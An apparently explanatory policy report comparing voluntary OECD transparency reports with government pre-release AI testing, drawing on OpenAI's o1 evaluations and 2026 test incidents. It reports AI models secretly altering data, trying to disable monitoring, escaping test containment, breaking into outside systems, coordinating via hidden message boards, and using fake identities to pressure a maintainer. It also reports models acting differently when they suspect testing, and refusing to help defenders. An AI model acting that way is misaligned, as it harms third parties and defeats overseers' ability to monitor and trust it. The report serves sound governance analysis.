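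### The limits of government testing

The institutes can test only some of the important models before release. They depend on a few American companies that have agreed to cooperate, and those companies can withhold individual models. The institutes can test Chinese open-weight models freely, but only after release, when it is too late to prevent their spread. If a developer keeps a model's weights private and refuses access, the institutes may never be able to test it properly.

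Testers may also have only days or weeks with a model that millions of people will then use for months, and some users will find better ways to draw out its abilities. A high score before release is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who helped found the American center and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools to close the gap.

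Secrecy makes the tests harder to judge, especially when governments withhold basic facts such as which models they tested and for how long. Under the June order, the NSA sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, several of which already have secure facilities, assess the standards. This would add an independent check without making the benchmarks public, though it would take up some of the 30 days.

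A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. UK AISI met this problem when it replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models' suspicion that they were being tested, and it is hard to tell how much. The problem affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do, although a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

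Finally, an institute usually can't stop a release. UK AISI can warn a company, and CAISI can do the same and pass its concerns to other parts of the US government. The US government can block a model, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic, but it used a law written for another purpose and had no published criteria. Elsewhere, a developer can disagree with the institute's findings and release the model anyway, unless a law restricts it.

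## Do the reports repeat what government tests produce?

Reports to the OECD repeat very little of what government tests produce. The reports mostly describe how a company works, while government institutes measure what one version of one model can do. The overlap is usually limited to saying that some testing took place, and sometimes who did it. Companies repeat a good deal of the same information across their own reports, system cards, safety policies and legal filings.

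| | Report to the OECD | Government test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's practices | One version of one model |
| Source of the evidence | The organisation itself | The institute's staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies |
| Timing | About once a year | Shortly before a release |
| Access | The organisation knows its own work; the OECD sees only the answers | Temporary use of the model |
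| Confidentiality | Public in full | The developer gets the findings; the public gets some or none |
| Main readers | Customers, policymakers, researchers | The developer and officials |
| After a bad result | No procedure, apart from possible delisting | The developer can fix the model or delay it, and a government may press it to |

A company's practices include decisions that no test of a model could reveal. In its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that a group of senior leaders reviews safety evaluations before major launches, and that a Deployment Safety Board set up with Microsoft also reviews some launches. A reader could know all about these committees and still not know whether OpenAI's latest model can break into a computer network. Bogen and colleagues see this wider view as the framework's particular strength, because it can connect individual models to how a company makes decisions.

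The source of the evidence matters because a company writing about itself chooses what to include, while in a government test the institute chooses the tasks and sees the failures as well as the successes. Timing also matters because a developer can act on a finding that arrives before release, but a yearly report may come out after the company has replaced the model.

The company's staff know how they trained the model and what worried them, but the OECD can't check their answers. An institute can test the model directly, but may know little about how the company built it.

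A government institute can also examine the dangerous or commercially sensitive material that companies have to leave out of their public reports. It can keep the results private, so the developer learns more from its work than the public does.

The readers therefore need different information. A bank choosing an AI supplier may want to know who handles incidents and how the supplier protects data, while an engineer repairing a safeguard needs the prompts that got past it.

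Finally, nothing in the OECD's procedure can hold back a release. A government that has seen what a model can do can at least ask for a delay, or for a limited launch like that of GPT-5.6. Before that launch, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' abilities, and told officials which partners would get early access. OpenAI rated all three versions "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

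### One model in both channels: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, after the American and British institutes had tested it. The institutes published their results on 18 December in a short overview (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and a technical report of more than 30 pages (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI's report to the OECD came out the following April, almost four months after the results.

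OpenAI's report links to the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024), so the card belongs in the comparison too.

| Fact about o1 | Institutes' technical report | OpenAI's report to the OECD | o1 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders tested its skill at AI research and development | Yes, the institutes | Yes, METR | Yes, METR |
| The US and UK institutes tested it | Yes | No | Yes, in one sentence |
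| The institutes' tasks and scores | Yes | No | No |
| Faults in the version the institutes tested | Yes | No | No |
| Apollo tested it for scheming | No | Yes, without results | Yes, with results |
| OpenAI's risk rating for it | No | No | Yes, medium overall |
| The UK institute's biology findings | No | No | No |
| How many days the institutes had | No | No | No |
| Changes OpenAI made because of the institutes' findings | No | No | No |

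The institutes' report and OpenAI's share only the two most general facts. Both have an entry on AI research and development, but the entries refer to separate tests by different organisations.

The institutes' main findings were as follows:

- **Cybersecurity:** o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptography challenges that no other model did. On the British institute's "apprentice"-level tasks, it scored 36%, and the best comparison model 46%.
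- **Biology:** o1 generally did worse than human experts on the American institute's multiple-choice questions about research tasks. It matched them at reading tables from research papers. With software tools, it came close to them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.
- **Software and AI development:** o1 scored 48% at improving machine-learning models, against 49% for the best comparison model. In the British institute's software engineering tests, it scored 50%, against 67%.

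US AISI and UK AISI also explain why these scores could be misleading. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one. It often had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their programs to help it recover from errors. A version that handled tools better might have scored higher. They also warn against reading the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release.

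OpenAI included none of this in its report to the OECD and did not connect the institutes with o1 there. The report links to the o1 card, which has one sentence about the institutes, where OpenAI mentions their evaluations and says they are "not included in this report".

A reasonable explanation for the gap in the card is that OpenAI may not have been free to describe the institutes' findings, which were published 13 days later. That doesn't explain the gap in April, when one more link would have led readers to the full results.

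OpenAI's report does point to some evidence that the institutes did not produce. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, which the institutes had no test for. It gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue the goal strongly, and then let it discover that the developer or user wanted something else. In one such test, according to the system card, o1 secretly altered data to suit its own goal in 19% of cases. In another, it tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system in 5% of cases. Apollo thought these abilities were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 was not good enough at acting on its own, although the tests were not designed to measure that risk.

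### Would OpenAI's own scores have duplicated the government's?

OpenAI could have copied its cybersecurity results from the system card into its report. OpenAI's tests look much like the American institute's. Both used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. Both gave the model several attempts at each challenge.

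| | OpenAI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | More than 100, from high-school to professional level | 40, from professional-level competitions |
| Attempts at each | 12 | 10 |
| o1's score on professional-level challenges | 13% | 45% |
| o1-preview's score on the same challenges | 16% | 35% |

The results differ even on whether o1 was better than its predecessor, o1-preview. OpenAI found that o1 did about the same or worse, and attributed most of the difference to o1-preview being better at following instructions. In the American test, o1 did better.

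The choice of challenges probably explains much of the gap between 13% and 45%. For its college and professional sets, OpenAI kept only challenges that took some skill to exploit, such as those requiring two or more linked steps. The American set included some challenges that a human team had solved within minutes. Of the 18 challenges that o1 solved, 11 had taken the first human team no more than 11 minutes. The model solved none of the 16 that had taken longer than 75 minutes.

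The model versions also differed. OpenAI tested a nearly final o1 with its safety training in place, while the institutes had a version with fewer safeguards. Chance could also have contributed, since the American score has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

The institutes' results do not show that OpenAI was wrong to rate o1's cybersecurity risk "Low". Still, a reader who saw only the company's 13% would have known less about o1 than one who also saw the institutes' figure. Copying the 13% into the OECD report would have improved the report, but would not have duplicated the government's evidence.

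Repeating a result exactly can also help readers catch errors. In a summary near the start of their technical report, the institutes give o1's apprentice-level score as 46%. Their results section and NIST's overview both give 36%, so the 46% is almost certainly a mistake.

### What changed by 2026

OpenAI now writes more about government tests, but it does so in its system cards. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, has separate sections on CAISI's biology tests, CAISI's cyber tests and UK AISI's cyber tests. The sections are short, and the two on cyber tests together fit within two pages, but a reader can still learn which institute tested which kind of ability in which model.

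Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire has a yes-or-no question about safety institutes, but the answer can't provide the same information. A "yes" from OpenAI for the third quarter of 2026 could refer to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or both.

A single word would also leave out the most useful part of a finding. In its tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a jailbreak that had taken six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Someone deciding how far to trust the safeguards would want to know all of this, especially that nobody outside the company had confirmed the fix.

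By 2026, the closest thing to a repeat of a government test was a company's summary of it in a system card. The institutes ran the tests, and OpenAI shared some of the results more widely.

### Where companies do repeat themselves

A large developer describes its safety work in many places, and the OECD questionnaire is only one of them:

| Document | Subject | Required? | What readers can learn about testing |
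|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the OECD | The whole organisation | No | General methods |
| Documents under the EU's code of practice | The company's rules and each powerful model | Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law | Often little, since most of the detail goes to regulators |
| Documents under California's SB 53 | The company's rules and each new advanced model | Yes, for large developers | A summary of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
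| System card | One model | Not in itself, though it can meet some legal duties | Tasks, scores and known weaknesses |
| Company safety framework | The company's rules | SB 53 requires one from large developers | Which risks the company tests for and what a high score leads to |

The EU code helps providers of general-purpose AI models meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the OECD's policy database entry, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), it covers transparency, copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, safety testing, incident reporting and governance. The questionnaire has the same main themes, except for copyright, which gets only one question in version 1.

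SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report, which they can include in a system card. The law also penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whereas the OECD can at most remove a company from its list for giving a false answer.

In a mapping that the OECD published in September 2026, CeSIA found that a little under half of version 2.0 aligns strongly or partly with the EU rules. If CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions, that would be about 14 of them. The OECD notes that the mapping does not necessarily reflect its official views.

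CeSIA measured how much of the OECD's form the EU rules cover, and its result means that a company that has done its EU paperwork has a good start on an OECD report. CeSIA did not measure how much of the EU rules the form covers. That share could be far lower, so a company that has filed an OECD report may still have most of its EU work to do.

Company frameworks overlap with the questionnaire even more directly. Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. In it, the company explains how it evaluates models for severe risks, protects their weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic's website lists the Hiroshima Code among the related commitments. The company describes what it thinks good practice should be, including where that goes further than the law, in a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader may need both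 documents to know what Anthropic has promised.

OpenAI took a similar approach in its 2025 report, which linked to 12 system cards and addenda. It described its Preparedness Framework in the first answer and referred to it again in several others. When asked whether it takes part in projects that support AI safety and risk evaluation, the company pointed to a largely unrelated answer about watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated content.

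### Repeated paperwork and repeated evidence

A company that copies a paragraph from a system card into an OECD report repeats the paperwork, but repeating the evidence requires rerunning the test or running another test of the same ability.

Apollo's work on o1 is an example of several documents leading to the same tests. Apollo published its own account, OpenAI summarised it in the system card, and OpenAI's report to the OECD links to the card. Apollo ran the tests once, so all three documents would lead a reader to any mistake it made.

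The institutes' cyber tests of o1 added evidence because the American and British teams used mostly different challenges and neither relied on OpenAI's scores. Readers had good reason to be more confident where all three sets of results agreed, and could investigate any differences.

If a company makes the same statement about its red-teaming in an OECD report, a system card and a document for California, the statement still has only one source, the company. However, the threat of a fine in California may make the company more careful.

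Repeating information from other documents has some value. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer the OECD's questions directly, even if they have to copy and paste. This gives the OECD a dated record of what the company said, which a link doesn't provide because the web page can change.

The drawback is that copies of a policy can stop matching. In the o1 card of December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards were added. Four months later, it told the OECD that a model with a "High" capability score needed sufficient safeguards before release. The two rules may often lead to the same decision, but a reader who followed the link from the report to the card could easily be unsure which one OpenAI was using.

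### The complaint about burden

Companies have a fair complaint about the paperwork. In her guest post for the OECD, Salesforce's Paula Goldman objected mainly to differences between countries' rules. The people Bogen and colleagues consulted also raised concerns about cost and duplication. Some said that version 1's open format added to the work because companies had to decide what to include and how to present it.

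Reporting is probably hardest for small firms. OpenAI has specialists to write about its testing and plenty of published text to reuse. A small firm that builds a product on another company's model may have neither, and may also have to ask that company for facts about training data or risk controls. The separate roles in version 2.0 should help.

The usual reply is that companies can use one set of answers for several regimes. Bogen and colleagues write that the framework's designers wanted to prevent duplicated effort, so they encouraged consistency with other systems. CeSIA makes the same argument about companies that have signed the EU code. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that large developers already work this way.

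This is a good reply to the complaint about writing the same thing twice, but it works less well where the regimes require different facts. That is one reason the OECD warns that a report does not amount to compliance elsewhere. With testing, for example, a company could copy a general description of its red-teaming from its OECD report into a document for California, but it would still have to add a summary of the risk assessment for the specific model it was releasing.

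The rules are also still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI called for updates to California's SB 53, so a template that fits the law now may need revision later. Companies could limit these revisions by keeping one dated record for each test, with the model version, tester, method and result. They could then use that record in system cards, OECD reports and legal filings, and readers could see that all three referred to the same test.

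## Could the reports or the tests replace each other?

Judging by the events of 2026, neither the reports nor the tests could replace the other. A report can't show how a new model will behave, and testing a model can't show how well a company handles its own security. But the case for relying on reports is better than it may look, and one of the year's incidents happened because a government institute was running a test.

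### The case for relying on reports

Reports take very little work to write. Even if each of the 35 reports filed under version 2.0 had taken 40 hours, ten times the OECD's upper estimate, the total would have been 1,400 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Government testing needs specialists, computing power and secure facilities, and even the small American center costs $10 million a year.

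Reports also cover organisations whose models no institute is likely to test. Infosys has reported from India and ai21 from Israel, and neither country belongs to the international network of testing institutes. Many companies also connect someone else's model to their own data and tools. A government could hardly test every such combination, but each company can describe the controls it uses.

A company that files a report doesn't have to hand over an unreleased model or let a foreign government test it, and it can leave out anything that would help an attacker. The report is also public, while government test results often stay private. Customers, journalists and former employees can compare what the company wrote with what it does, and the OECD can remove the company from the HAIP Brand.

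Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, comes closest to arguing that the reports could replace government tests. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes the framework as "a promising potential tool for driving coherent global AI governance". The group stressed that companies would report "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations" and argued that more consistent rules help companies that work in several countries. But neither the statement nor Salesforce's guest post for the OECD mentions government testing, so it would be unfair to count either as opposition to tests.

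Other supporters of disclosure also want regulation. An OECD blog post treats voluntary transparency as a supplement to regulation. Anthropic, which filed reports in both rounds, writes in its policy priorities that "AI companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe". It wants the law to require companies to publish evaluations of catastrophic risks and summaries of their safety tests.

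No prominent supporter of the framework seems to argue outright that governments should stop testing because companies file reports. The idea is still worth considering because a government short of money could find it attractive.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All the tests measured capabilities, so they ran with some safeguards off.

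OpenAI was testing several models on a set of very hard hacking problems without giving them open internet access. The models found ways around that restriction and left messages for one another on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 problems included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The models rarely gave up, even when a problem looked impossible.

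Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses AI to pick out serious warnings. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's staff found the activity on 19 July after a security alert, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement two days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

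Anthropic responded to OpenAI's news by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs for similar cases, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Two of those organisations said they had not noticed.

Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident, which it found in August while gathering records for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

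The UK AISI incident happened during a government test. The institute ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

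In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Incident | Who found it, and how | First public account | Developer's report to the OECD |
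|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, through its own monitoring; OpenAI, through a later security alert | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI filed between July and September, so it may or may not have known |
| Claude models break into outside systems | Anthropic, by searching records of old tests | 30 July, with a fourth case in September | Anthropic probably filed in June, before it knew |
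| Mythos 5 attacks a software project | UK AISI, through general security monitoring | 4 August | Anthropic probably filed in June, before the test |

The OECD's list gives only the quarter in which each report was filed, which was the second quarter of 2026 for Anthropic and the third for OpenAI. The OECD counts filings under version 2.0 from June, so Anthropic most likely filed that month. Its report can't include any of these discoveries unless the company revised the text before publication on 2 October. OpenAI could have filed before or after 21 July, so its report may or may not cover the break-in.

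Even a full account in OpenAI's OECD report would have come late, because the OECD put the company's answers online more than five weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also published their own findings on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that these publications still did not disclose everything.

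The OECD had an earlier public record of the events in a separate monitor it runs, which classifies AI incidents from news articles. The entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is dated 31 July.

### What a questionnaire could have shown

Question 8 of version 2.0, on the security of tests, is relevant to these incidents. OpenAI could truthfully have ticked the box for limits on outbound internet access, because it had set limits and did not know that its models could get round them. Anthropic could have ticked it too, since it believed that its tests had no connection to the internet. UK AISI could not honestly have ticked it for its cyber tests, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. The answers would therefore have made the two companies, which file reports, look safe, and would have revealed a risky choice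 only at UK AISI, which does not file them.

A questionnaire works better for choices than for mistakes, because people can describe a choice they know they have made:

| Fact | Could a report have included it before the summer? |
|---|---|
| Testers switched off some safeguards during cyber tests | Yes, it was a deliberate choice |
| UK AISI's cyber tests had open internet access | Yes, if institutes filed reports |
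| OpenAI's test environment had weaknesses that its models could exploit | No, OpenAI had not found them all |
| Anthropic's tests had an open connection by mistake | No, Anthropic thought it was closed |
| Some OpenAI staff had seen unusual agent activity | Only if the people writing the report had heard about it |
| Mythos 5 would attack outsiders to finish a task | No, someone had to run the right test |
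| A company has a procedure for investigating incidents | Yes, but not how well the procedure would work |

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of how a report can miss mistakes that the company hasn't found. At least two of its four incidents happened before it filed its report, one in January 2026 and at least one in April. Anthropic could still confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge, because nobody there had found the intrusions.

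A company can also be honest about an incident and still misunderstand it. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to think the real internet was part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, in which it reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. If Anthropic had filed with the OECD in August, the earlier explanation could have stayed in its report for a year.

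The yearly cycle is also far too slow for incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says these periods start when the company becomes aware of the problem. Those notices go to the authorities, so everyone else could still learn something from a public report months later.

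Voluntary disclosure may be more useful where the law has gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been posting messages to each other on a disused German wiki. The Next Web points out that the incident does not clearly fit any of the EU code's categories, since there was no obvious security breach or measurable harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" either.

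OpenAI promised a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. Some safety researchers replied that a voluntary framework would not go far enough. They have a point, because a company could leave out the incidents that embarrass it most. But a voluntary account is better than none, and OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident though no law clearly required it to.

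The best evidence for disclosure is that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic told the public about intrusions that two of the victims had missed. This worked because OpenAI had described a specific failure soon after finding it, so Anthropic knew what to look for. A yearly statement that a company tests its models in secure environments would probably not have prompted that search.

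Voluntary reports also leave out companies that don't volunteer. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé name Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose agents escaped their test environments. Meta has never filed a report. Chinese developers can't file one, but institutes can download and test their open-weight models without the developers' permission. If governments relied on reports alone, they would lose their best source of independent evidence about those models.

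### What the tests missed, and what one of them caused

Government tests gave a useful but only partial warning of the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cited the results as a sign that such models could sustain long and complex cyber operations. But the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an institute that tests models just before release would not have seen it. Testing the model on an institute's computers would not have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's network either.

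METR came closer by looking inside the companies. Before the July incident, it had studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR did not predict the attack on Hugging Face, but even this general warning required much more access than a questionnaire or a typical pre-release test would give.

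Anthropic's own checks before release also did not reveal behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the targets were real. It built one after the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

A few runs are enough to detect an 80% rate, so the hard part was thinking of the right exercise. No questionnaire could have produced that figure. The 30% is less certain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

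The UK AISI incident is the most awkward evidence for supporters of government testing. The institute had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. UK AISI accepts that its choices helped make the behaviour possible, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

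A supporter of reports could fairly point out that filling in a form doesn't carry the risk of an AI model harassing a stranger, as testing can. Every extra organisation that runs a powerful model without its usual safeguards is another place where a test can go wrong, and this includes government institutes with careful, well-meaning staff. An institute that can't contain the models it tests may do more harm than good.

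However, ending government tests would have prevented only the British incident. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests and would still have needed to know what their models could do. The British exercise also produced important evidence. UK AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The discovery was partly luck, since the institute had set out to compare two simulated networks, but Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem.

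The institute's faults look fixable. The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in cyber tests, and it is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It also plans to check that each exercise can be solved within the rules. These changes address the causes of the incident much more directly than replacing the tests with a questionnaire would.

### Could the tests replace the reports?

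At most five of the 35 reports under version 2.0 came from developers whose models an institute might want to test. Even if institutes tested all of those models, they would learn almost nothing about the other 30 organisations. RATP, for example, could connect a well-tested model to its own systems with poor controls, and the model's test scores would not show that.

This does not prove that the other 30 reports are valuable. Many have little to do with severe risks, and a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons could ignore most of them without losing much. The reports matter more to people who deal with the organisations that submitted them, such as a client deciding whether to let a supplier's AI agent read its files.

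For the large developers, reports cover matters that determined how bad the incidents became. Hugging Face caught the attack because it had working detection, though it has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. A test of the attacking model would not have shown these facts about an organisation's preparation.

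Handling incidents also depends on a developer's internal procedures. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble, but the information did not reach the right people in a form they could use. Anthropic found its old incidents because it had kept records and was willing to search them. An institute could test a model for months without learning who receives incident reports at the company, how long it keeps its records or when it tells a victim. A company can describe these procedures in a report, but only an investigation or a real incident will show whether they work.

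Tests before release also cannot show what a company does afterwards. A developer may change the safeguards, give the model new tools or discover an unforeseen form of misuse. An institute can test the model again, but the company has to explain how it watches for problems and decides when to withdraw a product. The OECD asked about part of this in version 1 of its framework, including whether an organisation uses incident reports from others to identify risks.

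Régis and colleagues argue that governments often can't estimate how likely an AI risk is, and that a model's behaviour in a controlled evaluation may not predict what it does in use. They suggest reducing weaknesses, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt. If they are right, knowing how a company would contain a failure becomes more important as tests become less reliable. The reports are a good place to publish that information, but so far companies' answers are often too general to help much.

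A government could instead send inspectors with legal powers to ask for incident logs and interview staff, which is a different activity from testing a model. This would give better evidence than a voluntary questionnaire, so the OECD's reports would be less useful to that government. They might be just as useful to the public and other countries, since inspectors often have to keep what they learn confidential.

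### Do published reports weaken the demand for testing?

A published report could make testing seem less urgent. A minister might point to a list of participating companies as proof that the industry is handling the problem, or a legislator might mistake the HAIP Brand for a safety certificate. A company might refuse a test, arguing that it had already explained its practices to the OECD.

No government has publicly cited the reports as a reason to cut a testing institute's budget or cancel a test, and no developer has publicly cited its report as a reason to refuse testers access. No public evidence links Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 to the company's OECD report.

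Official interest in testing has, if anything, grown since the framework opened in February 2025. In 2026 the United States set up its voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models. Worries about dangerous capabilities explain both developments much better than anything in the reports does. Still, the reports clearly did not stop the United States or the Commission from wanting more access.

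This is only weakly reassuring, because few people seem to know the reports well enough to be influenced by them. The risk could grow if the HAIP Brand became well known.

A more immediate danger is that old statements about testing could mislead readers. Anthropic's 2025 report refers to its Transparency Hub, which lists UK AISI among the outside organisations the company has worked with. That is still true after the company declined the test of Mythos 5.1, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the institute tests every new Claude model. The customer might then not ask whether anyone outside Anthropic had tested the latest one.

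## How can reports and government tests support each other?

A customer who reads that UK AISI has worked with Anthropic would need only a few more facts to avoid a wrong conclusion: which model the institute tested, when, and with how much access. Companies could put those facts in their OECD reports, and institutes could read the reports when they plan tests. Very little of this happened in 2026:

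| Route | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies describe each outside test in set fields | Exists in a non-profit's survey; proposed in part for OECD reports |
| Readers compare an institute's published results with a company's report | Possible for a few models |
| Institutes use reports to choose tests and claims to check | Proposed in general terms; no public example |
| The OECD asks for more information, or delists a company, after a test contradicts its report | The rules allow it; no public example |
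| Outside auditors check the controls that a company describes | Six companies have promised to hire auditors, but not to have them check OECD reports |

### A record of each outside test

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, already has a survey that serves much of this purpose. Twice a year, a panel of experts grades leading AI companies for the institute's index, partly based on the survey. Five of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) answered it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

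In the questions on external testing, a company names each tester and the risks that tester examined, then chooses from fixed options, with room for comments. The lowest level of access is to the ordinary version of the model, filters included. Higher levels include a version without filters, a "helpful-only" version that also lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, and direct access to the model's weights. Other questions cover the testers' independence, how long they had access, limits on their use of the model, and whether they may publish.

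OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.5 include much that is missing from its 2025 report to the OECD. CAISI and UK AISI received early access and tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards. UK AISI also saw prototype safeguards and unpublished material, such as the design of OpenAI's monitoring system. The highest level of access any outside tester had was to a helpful-only version of the model, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

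OpenAI also disclosed that the outside tests finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company, so they were "pre-deployment" only in relation to the public release. This timing matters because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Google's answers show why a form needs both tick-boxes and comments. Asked whether it had released the same version that it last tested, Google ticked the option for a company that had modified the model and described all the changes in its documentation. In the comment, it explained that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the summary in the model card did not mention them, so the tick alone would have been misleading. Google added that its fuller reports, like the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, give more detail.

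A well-designed reporting form doesn't guarantee informative answers. Anthropic's answer mentioned UK AISI and cybersecurity, then referred readers to its system cards and Transparency Hub. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute said xAI had confirmed that it used outside testers but had not named them.

The survey's questions on external testing also don't cover what the testers found or what the company changed as a result. The entry below adds both, along with a confirmation from the tester. **It is an illustration: the company, model, institute and results are invented.**

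| Field | Sample entry | In the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Example-3, second release candidate | Model only |
| Tester and area | AI Security Institute of Country A; cybersecurity | Yes |
| Ties to the company | None, apart from free use of the model for testing | Yes |
| Dates | 2 to 19 March 2027 | Length only |
| Access | Filters off, refusal training left in place; filters on for safeguard tests | Highest level only |
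| Limits on use | Higher than for paying customers, but capped | Yes |
| Company's records | Prompts and answers not kept | Yes |
| Stage | Before broad use by the company's staff | Yes |
| Publication | Institute may publish after a check for dangerous details | Yes |
| Finding | Testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts | No |
| Change | Company added a filter; testers then succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts | No |
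| Version released | Third release candidate, identical except for the new filter | Yes |
| Confirmation | Institute confirmed these facts on 2 April 2027 | No |

A company could fill this in within an hour or two if it had kept proper records. The entry on changes would probably be the most valuable, because it is the part readers can least often find elsewhere. For example, the institutes' public summary of their Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests did not include it. If the numbers were too sensitive to publish, the company could still write that the institute had found a weakness, that the company had added a filter, and whether the institute had tested the fix.

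### The Brookings recommendations

In their January 2026 review for Brookings, Bogen and colleagues recommended that the OECD set minimum expectations for reports, or add sub-questions where answers tend to be vague. They also wanted it to publish short examples of good answers. Their suggested sub-questions on risk include:

- how the company decides which risks come first, and what kinds of harm its rules cover
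- whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure
- who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, and how a problem reaches them
- when in a model's development staff identify, document and approve risks
- what the board oversees.

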